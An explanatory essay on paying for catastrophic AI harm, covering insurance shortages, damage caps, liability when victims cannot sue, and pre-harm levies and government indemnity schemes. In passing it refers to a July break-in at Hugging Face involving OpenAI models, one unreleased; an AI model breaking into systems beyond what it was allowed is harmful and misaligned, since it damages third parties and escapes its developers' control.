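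George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the article's reporter that the biggest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic similarly warned investors, in a passage quoted by National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have good legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, but insurers describe the same shortage, which makes the warning more credible.

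Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright dispute. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurers paid only part of the cost. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. In a large accident, the people holding those promises could compete with other victims for the same money.

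Developers have ordinary business insurance, such as general liability, cyber and professional policies. Most of these policies neither explicitly include nor explicitly exclude AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered this way. Trout thinks insurers will pay for most of the small AI accidents seen so far, because courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour. But he expects the same policies to exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the ways an AI system might do the most damage.

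Insurers are starting to withdraw silent cover. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American were among the first to ask American regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. In 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and it is considering others for AI agents. Insurers including AIG and Chubb can now use Verisk's wording.

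CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. A review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* found that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by the middle of 2026. The number of filings does not show how many customers have lost cover, because a filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and AIG says that, like many insurers, it adopts Verisk's forms automatically. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

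Most of these exclusions concern businesses that use AI, but they affect developers too. Suppose a delivery company's AI agent wrecks a supplier's computer systems. If the delivery company has no insurance for the damage and cannot pay, the supplier has more reason to sue the developer of the model. The exclusions may therefore lead to more claims against developers while reducing the total money available to victims.

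### Thousands of claims from one model

Insurance works best when accidents happen independently. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. It expects 100 claims a year, or $100 million. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about ten claims, so $130 million is enough in almost every year.

Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, and a single fault would affect them all at once. Each customer still has a 1% chance of a loss, and the insurer still pays an average of $100 million a year. But it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the remaining year, so it has to keep that money available all the time. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting their capital at risk, this costs the insurer almost $500 million a year, which its customers have to pay.

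| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money needed for a bad year | $130 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly cost of the extra capital | $1.5 million | $495 million |
| Premium per customer, before other costs | $10,150 | $59,500 |

Many customers would refuse to pay $59,500 to insure against an average loss of $10,000. The insurer could instead limit its total payout, but then customers would lose their cover in the year they all needed it.

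For most large risks, an insurer can pass part of the loss to reinsurers, which spread their risk across unrelated events, such as storms in one country and earthquakes in another. A fault in a widely used AI model could harm customers in both countries on the same day, which would make the losses harder to spread. CSIS compares the problem to insuring against terrorism or a pandemic. Customers already depend heavily on a few developers. Anthropic says that more than half of the 500 largest American companies each brought it at least $100,000 of revenue in the year to September 2026.

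The developer's own policy could also run out quickly. Insurers usually limit what they will pay for a single error, however many people sue over it. In an example from Trout, a technology company with a limit of $5 million per claim faces 50 lawsuits over one data breach. Its insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50 combined.

American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus (assets minus liabilities) of about $1.1 trillion. The entire surplus would cover about 11% of the harm from a $10 trillion catastrophe. But insurers also need that money to protect everyone else they insure against unexpectedly large losses from fires, storms and car crashes. Trout estimates that the industry has promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover, based on yearly premiums of $0.9 trillion and a typical price of 2% to 3% of the amount insured.

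### When the law limits what a developer pays

A government can cap damages below what a developer could pay, which has the same effect as the developer having fewer assets. In the $10 trillion case, with a $20 billion cap, the safeguard would save the large developer $20 million a year instead of $260 million.

Lawmakers may still want a cap as part of a wider bargain. Trout has argued elsewhere that developers should be strictly liable for a narrow group of catastrophes, but only up to a limit. Victims would be more likely to win because they would not have to prove carelessness, and insurers would know the most they could have to pay. However, the limit would weaken deterrence for any developer that could pay more.

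A bill introduced in Illinois in 2026, which OpenAI supported, offered developers much more protection. It would shield them from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer must have published safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that was merely careless could still qualify.

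A developer that met these conditions would in effect have a cap of zero. If both accidents in the $10 trillion case counted as critical harms, the safeguard would save that developer nothing in damages. The shield would still give it a reason to publish reports and avoid obvious recklessness, but liability would give it no reason to do more. The shield would also remove liability for $1 billion accidents, which the leading developers can afford to pay.

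Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, largely shields websites and social networks from liability for what their users post. Analysts at Moody's expect it to protect AI companies less, because their systems help create the content. AI developers also use contracts to limit what their customers can claim from them. A contract cannot bind someone who never signed it, so such limits would not have stopped Hugging Face from suing OpenAI over the July break-in.

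Recent proposals in Congress go in the opposite direction from the Illinois bill. On September 30, 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when people misuse them (Grande 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). When Anthropic went public in November, some investors were worried about a crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress the following year.

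Making it easier to sue raises the chance that a developer has to pay, but not the amount it can pay. Suppose victims of the large developer would currently win half the time. The safeguard is then worth $130 million a year to the developer. A law that let victims win every time would double this to $260 million, still far below the safeguard's cost of $1 billion. Criminal penalties are not limited by what the developer can pay.

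### From $1 billion to $10 trillion

The table shows who could pay for a single accident if the law did not cap liability. Private insurance makes little difference to any of the results because so little cover is available for AI.

| Size of harm | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic | OpenAI and xAI | Small start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Very probably | Doubtful |
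| $20 billion | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| $1 trillion | Only if most of their market value survives | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | No |
| $10 trillion | No | No | No | No |

Liability for a $1 billion accident should work fairly well on the leading developers if victims can prove their case. OpenAI's reported insurance would cover less than a third of that amount, so the company would have to pay the rest itself. A small start-up might have to sell itself to pay, and it might not find a buyer.

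Anthropic could now pay $20 billion from cash, which Trout could not have assumed in 2025. OpenAI could probably find the money too, given how much investors have put into the company, but this is partly guesswork because its accounts are not public. xAI's ability to pay depends on whether victims could claim against SpaceX as a whole.

Even the richest companies could not pay $1 trillion out of the net assets that Trout found in 2025. They would have to rely on the value of their continuing businesses. Amazon's shops and Google's search advertising might survive an AI disaster reasonably well, so those companies are better placed than Anthropic, which sells little except AI. Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion at its listing, but to pay $1 trillion it would have to keep two-thirds of that value after causing one of the worst accidents in history.

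No developer could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe. In the hypothetical case, a developer would have to be able to pay $1.98 trillion before liability alone made the $1 billion safeguard worth buying. Anthropic, at $1.5 trillion, and SpaceX, at $1.77 trillion, would both fall short even if the accident did not reduce their market value.

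## Harms that leave nobody able to sue

Suppose the developer in the $10 trillion case had unlimited money. Strict liability would then lead it to adopt the $1 billion safeguard, which would save it $5.01 billion a year in expected damages. But if the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody could bring a claim. The safeguard would then save the developer only $10 million a year in damages for smaller incidents, so the developer would reject it however much money it had.

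Extinction would leave nobody able to sue, but victims of less extreme harms may not sue either. Each may have lost too little, or they may be unable to tell whose system hurt them. Some have not been born yet, and others may be unable to sue when the law protects whoever is responsible or when that party is in another country. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, treated the chance of escaping a lawsuit and the inability to pay as separate weaknesses of liability.

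Gabriel Weil wants liability to be the main way of controlling AI risk (Harvard College, 2026). But in *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) lists harms that liability cannot easily address: structural harms such as election interference, harms at the end of a long causal chain, catastrophes that come without smaller warning incidents, and harms by foreign developers or governments.

### A ceiling on payment and a lower chance of paying

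Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put both weaknesses into one formula. If q is the chance that victims sue, the firm minimises

x + p(x) q min(D, A).

Too little money lowers A, the firm's payable value, while a missing plaintiff lowers q. In the $100 billion case, a developer worth $16 billion that always faces a claim spends $300 million on care. A developer with unlimited money and a 16% chance of having to pay spends the same, because an accident costs each of them $16 billion on average. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that the two problems have identical effects in this simple model whenever q equals A/D. The effects separate once the size of the harm or the kind of precaution changes:

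| | Worth $16 billion, pays every time | Unlimited money, pays 16% of the time | Unlimited money, never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care against a $100 billion accident | $300 million | $300 million | Nothing |
| Care against a $1 trillion accident | $300 million | $1.2 billion | Nothing |
| Care against a $100 billion accident if courts multiply damages by 6.25 | $300 million | $900 million | Nothing |
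| Most it would pay for a shutdown that limits the harm to $20 billion | Nothing | $320 million | Nothing |

If the $100 billion accident has a 2.5% probability, as in the last row, the shutdown is worth $2 billion to society. The rich developer sees 16% of that benefit.

A developer can also have both problems. If the developer worth $16 billion had only a 16% chance of paying, it would spend $60 million on care.

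If the chance of paying is zero, larger awards do nothing, since any multiple of zero is still zero.

The formula also treats q as fixed, but in a catastrophe it may depend on how many people survive. Suppose a safeguard would turn an extinction into a disaster with many survivors. A developer with unlimited money would owe the survivors trillions if it had used the safeguard and nothing if it had not, so liability would give it a reason to leave the safeguard out.

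### Extinction and collapse

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Filan pointed out that it is too late to sue after the end of the world. Weil agreed, and added that the same is true of any disaster that stops the courts from working. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of his main paper on the subject, Weil notes that suing several companies together makes more money available for damages, but that this does not help if nobody is alive to collect it.

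Even if a court survived human extinction, American law might value the harm at nothing. When someone dies, the estate can sue for what the person suffered before death, such as pain, medical bills and lost wages, and close relatives can sue for their own losses. In almost every state, nobody can claim for the value that life had to the person who died. A quick and painless extinction would involve no medical bills and leave no relatives, so the damages would logically be zero.

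Weil doubts that courts would apply this reasoning in full, but he wants state legislatures to let relatives also claim the value of the life lost. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. For eight billion people, that comes to $80 quadrillion, 8,000 times the harm in the $10 trillion case.

An advance levy would help here, because the state would collect it before the harm occurred. But somebody would have to estimate the risk, and small differences in the estimate would matter a great deal. If extinction is valued at a loss of $80 quadrillion, a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected cost of $80 billion, and a one-in-ten-million chance $8 billion. There are no past human extinctions to help determine which probability is more accurate.

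Weil proposes charging developers more after near misses. He accepts that this fails if a catastrophe comes without one, a problem that a levy avoids because it does not depend on any warning.

### Would fear of dying be enough?

Weil argues that the risk of destroying itself doesn't give a developer enough reason to avoid destroying the world, because its own loss would be far smaller than everyone else's. He imagines a system with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of earning its developer $100 billion, for an expected gain of $50 billion.

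Suppose the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, and 10,000 people have a say in its decisions or interests it cares about. If each of them values their own life at $10 million, the developer's side stands to lose $1.6 trillion, compared with $80 quadrillion for humanity.

| Chance of extinction | Expected loss to the developer's side | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $160,000 | $8 billion |
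| 1 in a million | $1.6 million | $80 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.6 billion | $80 trillion |
| 1 in 10 | $160 billion | $8 quadrillion |

At a one-in-a-million risk, the release is an excellent bet for the developer and a bad one for the world, as Weil says. But his conclusion depends on the numbers he uses. If a life were worth $5 million, the expected loss would be $40 billion and the release would be worthwhile. It could also be worthwhile if customers gained much more from the system than they paid for it. However, Weil also counts the loss of all future civilisation, which weighs strongly against the release.

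With these figures, society should refuse the release once the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 1.6 million, but the developer has a selfish reason to refuse only above about 1 in 32. Between those two thresholds, the developer's fear of dying is too weak to stop a release that society should refuse. Weil wants the law to make developers "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world".

If the chance of doom is above 1 in 32, self-interest should be enough to stop a developer. Filan pointed out that many people put the chance above 10%, though for AI development as a whole and not for one system. A developer that believed this of its own system would stop without any threat of damages, unless it expected a rival to release something equally dangerous anyway. If it went ahead, it most likely thought the risk was much lower. Filan therefore asked how anyone could tell whether the danger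 comes mainly from bad incentives or from mistaken beliefs.

Weil called this a fair criticism. He gave the example of Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who does not really believe that AI threatens human existence and so would not worry much about paying for such harm. Damages cannot correct this belief in time, because a developer would pay them only after the harm, if at all.

In Shavell's 1983 model, a low chance of paying weakens care, and underestimating the risk weakens it further. Underestimating the risk also weakens care when the developer could pay in full. Suppose a developer that could pay for a whole $100 billion accident believes the accident is a tenth as likely as it really is. It spends about $220 million on care instead of $900 million, and the true probability of the accident is 3.2% instead of 1%.

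A levy would help with this because it would be based on the state's estimate of the risk instead of the developer's. If the state knew the true risk and lowered the charge as care increased, the same developer would spend $900 million even while thinking the charge absurd. But if the state shared the developer's mistake, the levy would be too low by the same factor of ten. Part of Shavell's model assumes that a regulator knows something about the danger that firms do not, which may well be false for advanced AI. Weil doubts that Congress knows better than the developers do. He adds that no policy short of a ban would prevent a system that looked safe to everyone from killing everyone.

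### Small losses and unknown causes

Suppose a fault in a popular AI model costs 100 million people $200 each. The total harm is $20 billion, but few people would go to court over $200. The victims can combine their claims in one lawsuit, called a class action, if their losses are similar enough and a lawyer thinks the case is worth taking. Otherwise the developer pays little or nothing.

A levy could cover thinly spread harm if somebody can measure it. Lost money would be fairly easy to count, but a tax authority would have as much trouble as a court in putting a price on damage to an election. Weil thinks AI-generated misinformation is unlikely to lead to a successful claim at all.

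Large harms can also go uncompensated if nobody knows who caused them. Courts usually require a victim to show a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the harm. Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital network, and investigators know only that the model came from one of three developers, each equally likely. Under this rule, none of the developers would have to pay, because each has only a one-third chance of being responsible, even though one of them supplied the model.

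Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, shows that this test can make a firm pay too much or too little. In his example, a firm's activity adds a 30% risk of a loss of 1,000 to a natural risk of 10%, so the firm should expect to pay 300. If most of the unclear cases have natural causes, the firm pays for none of them and expects to pay only 240. If the firm caused most of the unclear cases, it pays for all of them, including the natural ones, and expects to pay 350. If it instead pays in proportion to the probability that it caused each loss, it expects to pay 300. In the hospital case, each developer would pay a third of the damage.

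A levy avoids the question of who caused a particular accident, since each developer pays for the risk of its own system. But the authority still has to judge how risky each system is.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects AI harm to be much easier to trace than climate damage. Everyone's emissions contribute to a flood, so its victims would have to sue nearly everyone. An AI accident is more likely to involve a particular system with a known developer, as the Hugging Face break-in did. AI is also harder to tax than carbon, because two models of the same size can carry very different risks. Weil therefore prefers liability to a tax for AI.

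Harm from climate change is hard to trace, however, so AI harm can be much easier to trace and still leave many victims without a claim. In the case of extinction, nobody would be left to sue, even if the cause could be traced perfectly.

Even when the victims survive and the cause is known, the developer may not be liable. Courts limit liability to reasonably foreseeable harms, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. Weil gives the example of a driver who carelessly cuts someone off in traffic and delays them by 30 seconds. Two miles later, another car hits the delayed driver. The accident would not have happened without the first driver's carelessness, but the first driver owes nothing for it.

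The same could happen with AI. In another of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead, takes less care, and releases a system that injures someone. The victim might be able to sue OpenAI, but no court would plausibly make Meta pay. In theory a levy could charge Meta for its part in the race, but the authority setting it would have to predict how Meta's competitors would react and how much less care they would take, so a levy looks impractical here. Weil suggests that some direct regulation of openly published models may be needed.

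### People not yet born

Future generations cannot sue now, and by the time they can, it may be too late. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan list legal time limits among the factors that make a firm less likely to pay. Some limits start only when the harm is discovered. Under American environmental law, for example, a claim for damage to natural resources can be filed within three years after the loss is discovered. This helps victims of slow harms if the firm has not closed by then.

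*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes AI harms that could build up slowly across borders, including damage to the environment, culture and public information. People born decades later would find it hard to show what their world would have been like without that damage. If humanity went extinct, the people who would have lived later would never exist, so nobody could claim for them even in principle.

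Governments sometimes act when no one can be held responsible. American and European laws provide for cleaning up pollution even if nobody can identify the polluter. Cleanup repairs the damage but gives polluters no reason to prevent it.

A levy could charge developers now for harm to people in the future. The authority would have to decide how much those people count, which is a moral question as well as a scientific one. Counting just one further generation of eight billion people, at $10 million per life, would double the expected cost of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from $80 billion to $160 billion. Present voters would bear some of the cost of that decision, and future people would have no vote on it.

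### Foreign developers and governments

A victim may also know who caused the harm and still be unable to make them pay. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised the question of which country's courts should hear such a case and which country's laws should apply.

AI products often involve companies in several countries. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is uncertain whether they have one against the American developer, which is probably much richer.

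A court can order a foreign developer to pay, but it cannot easily collect if the developer has few assets in the country. Weil warns that strict liability rules in one country may also encourage developers to move to another. He suggests that countries, especially the United States and China, sign treaties to enforce each other's judgments, but concedes that this may not be feasible.

The state could collect a levy from foreign developers that want to sell in the country by making payment a condition of access. If a developer had no customers or property there, its system could still cause harm across the border, but the state would need the cooperation of the developer's own government to collect a levy, just as it would to collect damages.

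Governments are even harder to deter. They generally have sovereign immunity, so people can sue them only with their consent. Even if a government agreed to pay for harm by its AI systems, the money would come from taxpayers, and Weil expects officials to respond more to political pressure than to financial loss. The problem would grow if governments took over the leading AI developers.

Advance payment does not solve the problem of constraining governments. If a defence ministry paid a levy to the treasury, the money would move from one part of the government to another, and the legislature could raise the ministry's budget to cover the charge. Weil thinks this problem will probably need other measures, such as building AI systems that refuse to break the law on an official's behalf.

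## A levy charged before any harm

A firm that could not pay for the harm from an accident may still be able to pay a levy equal to the expected harm. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 in assets that releases pollution with a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. If the harm occurs, victims can collect only a tenth of their losses, so liability gives the firm too little reason to prevent it. But the expected harm is just $10,000, which the firm can afford, so the state can charge it the full amount before the release.

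Similarly, the large developer in the $10 trillion case could pay for only a twentieth of the catastrophe, but the expected harm is $10 billion a year, or 2% of what it could pay.

### Who pays, and when

To design a levy, the state has to decide who pays, which event triggers the charge, what to calculate it on, and what the payer can do to lower the bill. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, notes that the payer could be the developer, the business that uses the model or the owner of the data centre. For catastrophic risk the developer is the natural choice, since it trains the model, tests it and decides when to release it, whereas a data-centre owner could do little in response to the levy except raise its prices.

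The event that triggers the levy affects which dangers it covers. One of the two OpenAI models involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face was still unreleased, so a charge on releases or sales would not have applied to it. A charge on each training run would come early enough, but a developer that has already paid it saves nothing by adding safeguards later. With a yearly charge for operating the system, a developer can still reduce future payments by adding safeguards.

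A yearly charge does not suit models that anyone can download, because the developer can no longer control or recall them. The state would have to charge for all their expected future harm when the developer releases them. Faivre and Cen similarly distinguish harms that grow with use, such as the strain on electricity supplies, from harms that are hard to reverse, such as those from powerful models available without safeguards. They suggest taxing the hard-to-reverse harms early, close to the developer.

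Ideally, the levy would be based on expected harm. That cannot be measured directly, so most proposals base it on something that can, such as computing power or electricity.

Whatever the levy is based on, the developer should have to pay it before running the system. If the state sent a $10 billion bill at the end of the year, the small developer, worth $2 billion, could go bankrupt instead of paying in full.

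### Charging only for what liability misses

Liability already makes developers pay for part of the expected harm. The levy should cover only the rest:

probability of harm × (harm − payable value).

This is the uncovered expected harm. If the developer could pay for the whole accident, the levy is zero.

The large developer therefore owes $9.5 billion a year, 0.1% of the $9.5 trillion it could not pay. It owes no levy for the $1 billion incident, because it could pay in full.

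The $1 billion safeguard halves the probability of catastrophe, so it halves the levy to $4.75 billion. It also still saves the developer $260 million a year in expected damages. The developer's total saving is $5.01 billion, which equals what the safeguard saves society and exceeds its price, so the developer now buys it.

If the state charged the full $10 billion on top of liability, the developer would pay twice for the first $500 billion of damage. The safeguard would then be worth $5.26 billion to the developer, $250 million more than it is worth to society. The developer might also shut down a system worth running, because with the safeguard the system would cost the developer $6.26 billion a year but cost society only $6.01 billion.

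The levy also takes away the advantage that small firms get from having little to lose:

| Each year, without the safeguard | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages | $520 million | $22 million |
| Levy | $9.5 billion | $9.998 billion |
| Total | $10.02 billion | $10.02 billion |

The small developer cannot pay this levy from its own funds, so it could not run the system unless it persuaded investors that the system would earn enough to cover the levy. Keeping the system from running is the right outcome if it is worth less than it costs society. But investors sometimes turn down good projects, so the levy could also keep out small firms with valuable systems.

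Moving assets out of victims' reach no longer saves a developer money either. If the large developer borrows $300 billion and hands the money to its shareholders, its expected damages fall by $300 million a year, but its levy rises by the same amount. But the state would have to notice the change. A developer that moved its assets the day after its assessment would keep the saving until the next one.

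The formula needs one more term for harms that may not lead to a claim. Using the earlier symbols, where q is the chance that victims sue, the levy becomes

p × (D − q × min(D, A)).

If victims of the $10 trillion catastrophe would sue only half the time, the large developer's levy would be $9.75 billion. If nobody would be left to sue, q is zero and every developer owes the full $10 billion, however rich it is.

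Shavell derived a similar rule for firms that can pay but may escape a lawsuit. In his model, the best tax equals the expected harm that firms would not have to pay for through liability, and the state should keep full liability alongside the tax. Liability still gives firms a reason to take precautions that the tax authority cannot observe, such as reading test logs carefully.

### A levy based on size

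Suppose the tax authority cannot tell whether a developer uses the safeguard, so it charges by model size. If models of this size usually carry a 0.1% annual risk, the large developer owes $9.5 billion whether or not it uses the safeguard.

| Large developer's yearly cost, including the safeguard | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $520 million | $1.26 billion |
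| Liability and a levy based on risk | $10.02 billion | $6.01 billion |
| Liability and a levy based on size | $10.02 billion | $10.76 billion |

The safeguard still costs $1 billion and saves the developer only $260 million, so the developer rejects it. The levy now affects only whether the developer runs the system. If the system brings in $8 billion a year, the developer shuts it down, although society would gain almost $2 billion a year from running it with the safeguard. If it brings in $12 billion, the developer runs it without the safeguard, which costs society $4.01 billion a year more than running it with the safeguard.

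A levy based on size also charges safe and dangerous developers of the same size the same amount. Leaving liability aside, suppose one system causes $5 billion of expected harm a year and another of the same size causes $15 billion. If the authority cannot tell them apart, the best it can do in Shavell's model is charge each the average, $10 billion. If the safer system brings in $8 billion a year and the more dangerous one $12 billion, the safer one closes although it does more good than harm, and the other stays open although it does more harm than good.

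Even so, a crude levy may be much better than none. Under liability alone, the large developer would run a system that brings in only $3 billion a year, at a loss to society of about $7 billion, whereas the size levy would stop the developer from running it. Shavell finds that liability works better than a crude tax only if whoever causes the harm is likely enough to have to pay for it. Under liability, the large developer would pay for just 5% of the expected harm from the $10 trillion catastrophe, and for none of it if nobody survives to sue.

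The state could improve a size levy by offering discounts for safeguards it can check. A $4.75 billion discount for the safeguard would give the large developer the same incentive as the levy based on risk. But the discount would not encourage developers to invent safeguards not yet on the state's list.

### The AI taxes proposed so far

The recent American proposals that Faivre and Cen list are mostly meant to share AI's profits or deal with the side effects of data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose a one-time tax on large AI firms, based on company stock, and put the proceeds in a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what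 appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use.

Researchers have suggested other bases for a levy. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose that customers who buy access to a language model pay a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text it processes. They want to protect governments' revenue and people's living standards as AI replaces workers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) considers discouraging waste by taxing electricity, carbon emissions and the number of calculations a company performs.

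None of these taxes would depend on the chance that a system causes a catastrophe. In Virginia, two companies that used the same amount of electricity would owe the same tax even if only one had adopted the safeguard. A tax on electricity or calculations could make safety slightly more expensive, because testing a model uses both.

Still, a risk levy could use parts of the existing tax system. Tax authorities already know how to assess, collect and audit payments, and Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation. But Senate rules allow opponents to strike out provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget, so the system for assessing each model's risk might need a separate law. Faivre and Cen also consider the expected harm from an AI catastrophe inherently speculative, which makes it much harder to tax than electricity.

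### A compulsory government indemnity

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed a charge aimed directly at catastrophic risk. Under its AI Disaster Insurance Program, the government would promise to cover developers' liability for disasters. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run.

Trout recommends basing the fee on "effective compute", which is the number of calculations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. If a new method gets twice as much out of each calculation, the same number of calculations counts double. Under a tax on calculations alone, a developer could use the new method to train a more powerful model without paying more.

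Trout proposes a method for setting the fees but no rate in dollars. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each one is. The scale of fees would then stay fixed until the next survey, perhaps for a year. Developers could see from the survey questions which risks they had to reduce to lower their fees.

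The right fee depends on how much of the damage the state covers. If it covers only the damage beyond the large developer's own $500 billion, the fee should be $9.5 billion a year, the same as the levy calculated above. If it also covers the first $500 billion, the developer no longer pays victims anything, so the fee has to rise to $10 billion. The developer would then also have less reason to take precautions that the experts cannot see.

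Trout's choice of base conflicts somewhat with his aims. He criticises the indemnity fees that American nuclear operators paid, which depended on a plant's power output, because they did not reward other precautions. A fee that depends only on effective compute would have much the same fault. Suppose ten developers run systems like the large developer's, and the experts estimate one average risk for all of them. If a single developer adopted the safeguard, the average would fall by 5% and everyone's fee would drop by $475 million. That developer would also save $260 million in expected damages, for a total gain of $735 million. The safeguard costs $1 billion, so the developer would not adopt it.

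Trout also mentions setting a separate fee for each developer. This would solve the problem if the experts could judge each developer's safeguards separately, as they would have to for any levy based on risk.

### Using the fees for safety research

A developer that pays for safety research often helps its competitors too, so each developer has a reason to wait for the others to pay. Trout wants to use some of the fees to match what developers contribute to research. He would divide the money by quadratic financing, a method that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl designed for projects that benefit many people.

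Developers and research institutions would propose projects, and each developer would choose which to support. If the developers give c₁, c₂ and so on to a project, it receives a total of

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

The state pays the difference between this total and the developers' own contributions, so a project with several supporters gets far more than one with a single large backer:

| Contributions | Total for the project | Paid by the state |
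|---|---|---|
| $100 million from one developer | $100 million | Nothing |
| $25 million from each of four | $400 million | $300 million |
| $10 million from each of ten | $1 billion | $900 million |

The formula is meant to correct each developer's tendency to ignore the benefit to others. If S is the sum of the square roots of the contributions, one more dollar from a developer that has given c dollars raises the project's total by S/√c dollars. The developer stops giving when that increase is worth one dollar to it, so each dollar the project receives is then worth √c/S dollars to that developer. These values add up to one dollar across all developers, so the project grows until another dollar of research is worth one dollar to the developers as a group.

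This is also the right amount for society if the fees make developers pay for all the expected harm. Without the fees, the large developer would gain only about a twentieth of what society gains from research that makes a catastrophe less likely, so it would contribute much too little even with matching funds.

A developer could cheat by pretending to be several contributors. If it split $100 million between four fake names, it could collect $300 million in matching funds from the state. Real developers could also agree to support one another's projects to increase the matching funds, and such deals would be easier to make because few companies train the largest models. Trout accepts that the scheme would need defences against both tactics and that the method needs more testing in practice.

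### Why the fee becomes a tax when everyone dies

If the government survived the $10 trillion catastrophe, it would owe victims $9.5 trillion under the cheaper version of the indemnity. That is more than the American federal government spends in a year, and the large developer, paying fees of $9.5 billion a year, would need 1,000 years to cover it. The government would probably have to borrow most of the money. Victims would still have a promise of payment, so it makes sense to call the scheme insurance.

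After human extinction, there would be no government to pay and nobody to receive the money. Trout says in a footnote that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks, and he says his scheme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax. The only purpose of the part of the fee that covers extinction is to make the developer reduce the risk, and it protects neither the developer nor its victims from financial loss.

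The state therefore does not need to save this part of the fee for future claims and can spend it at once, for example on safety research. An insurer that sets its prices too low eventually loses money on claims, but no claims would ever show the state that it had charged too little for extinction risk. Meanwhile, developers would stand to save billions of dollars by persuading it to charge less. Faivre and Cen count lobbying among the main weaknesses of AI taxes in general, and it could be especially damaging here.

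### Running costs

Shavell notes in *The Corrective Tax versus Liability* that governments rarely use corrective taxes except against pollution. One reason he suggests is that liability costs less to run, because courts act only after somebody suffers harm. If a developer had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the state would make about 1,000 annual assessments, on average, for every catastrophe.

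The cost of inspection looks bearable for AI because few companies train the largest models, and the safeguard produces a net gain of $4.01 billion a year at the large developer alone. Inspecting that developer for $100 million a year would use about 2.5% of that gain, and revenue from the levy could fund the inspections.

### When the benefits go to other people

A levy that charges for all the expected harm can make a developer shut down a useful system if the developer receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a system earns the large developer $4 billion a year and is worth another $10 billion a year to customers and other people, beyond what they pay. With the safeguard, the system costs society $6.01 billion a year, so society gains about $8 billion. But under the levy the developer would lose $2.01 billion a year and shut the system down.

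The developer could try to raise its prices. Faivre and Cen note that a corrective tax often works this way, because higher prices reduce demand for the harmful activity. But if a scientist uses the model to find a new drug, most of the benefit may go to patients who never bought access to the model, and the developer cannot charge them.

Weil answers a similar objection to strict liability by saying that governments should reward the benefits separately, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Letting developers avoid paying for their risks is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it helps those with the most dangerous systems most. In the example, a fixed grant of $3 billion a year would keep the system running, and the safeguard would still save the developer the full $5.01 billion.

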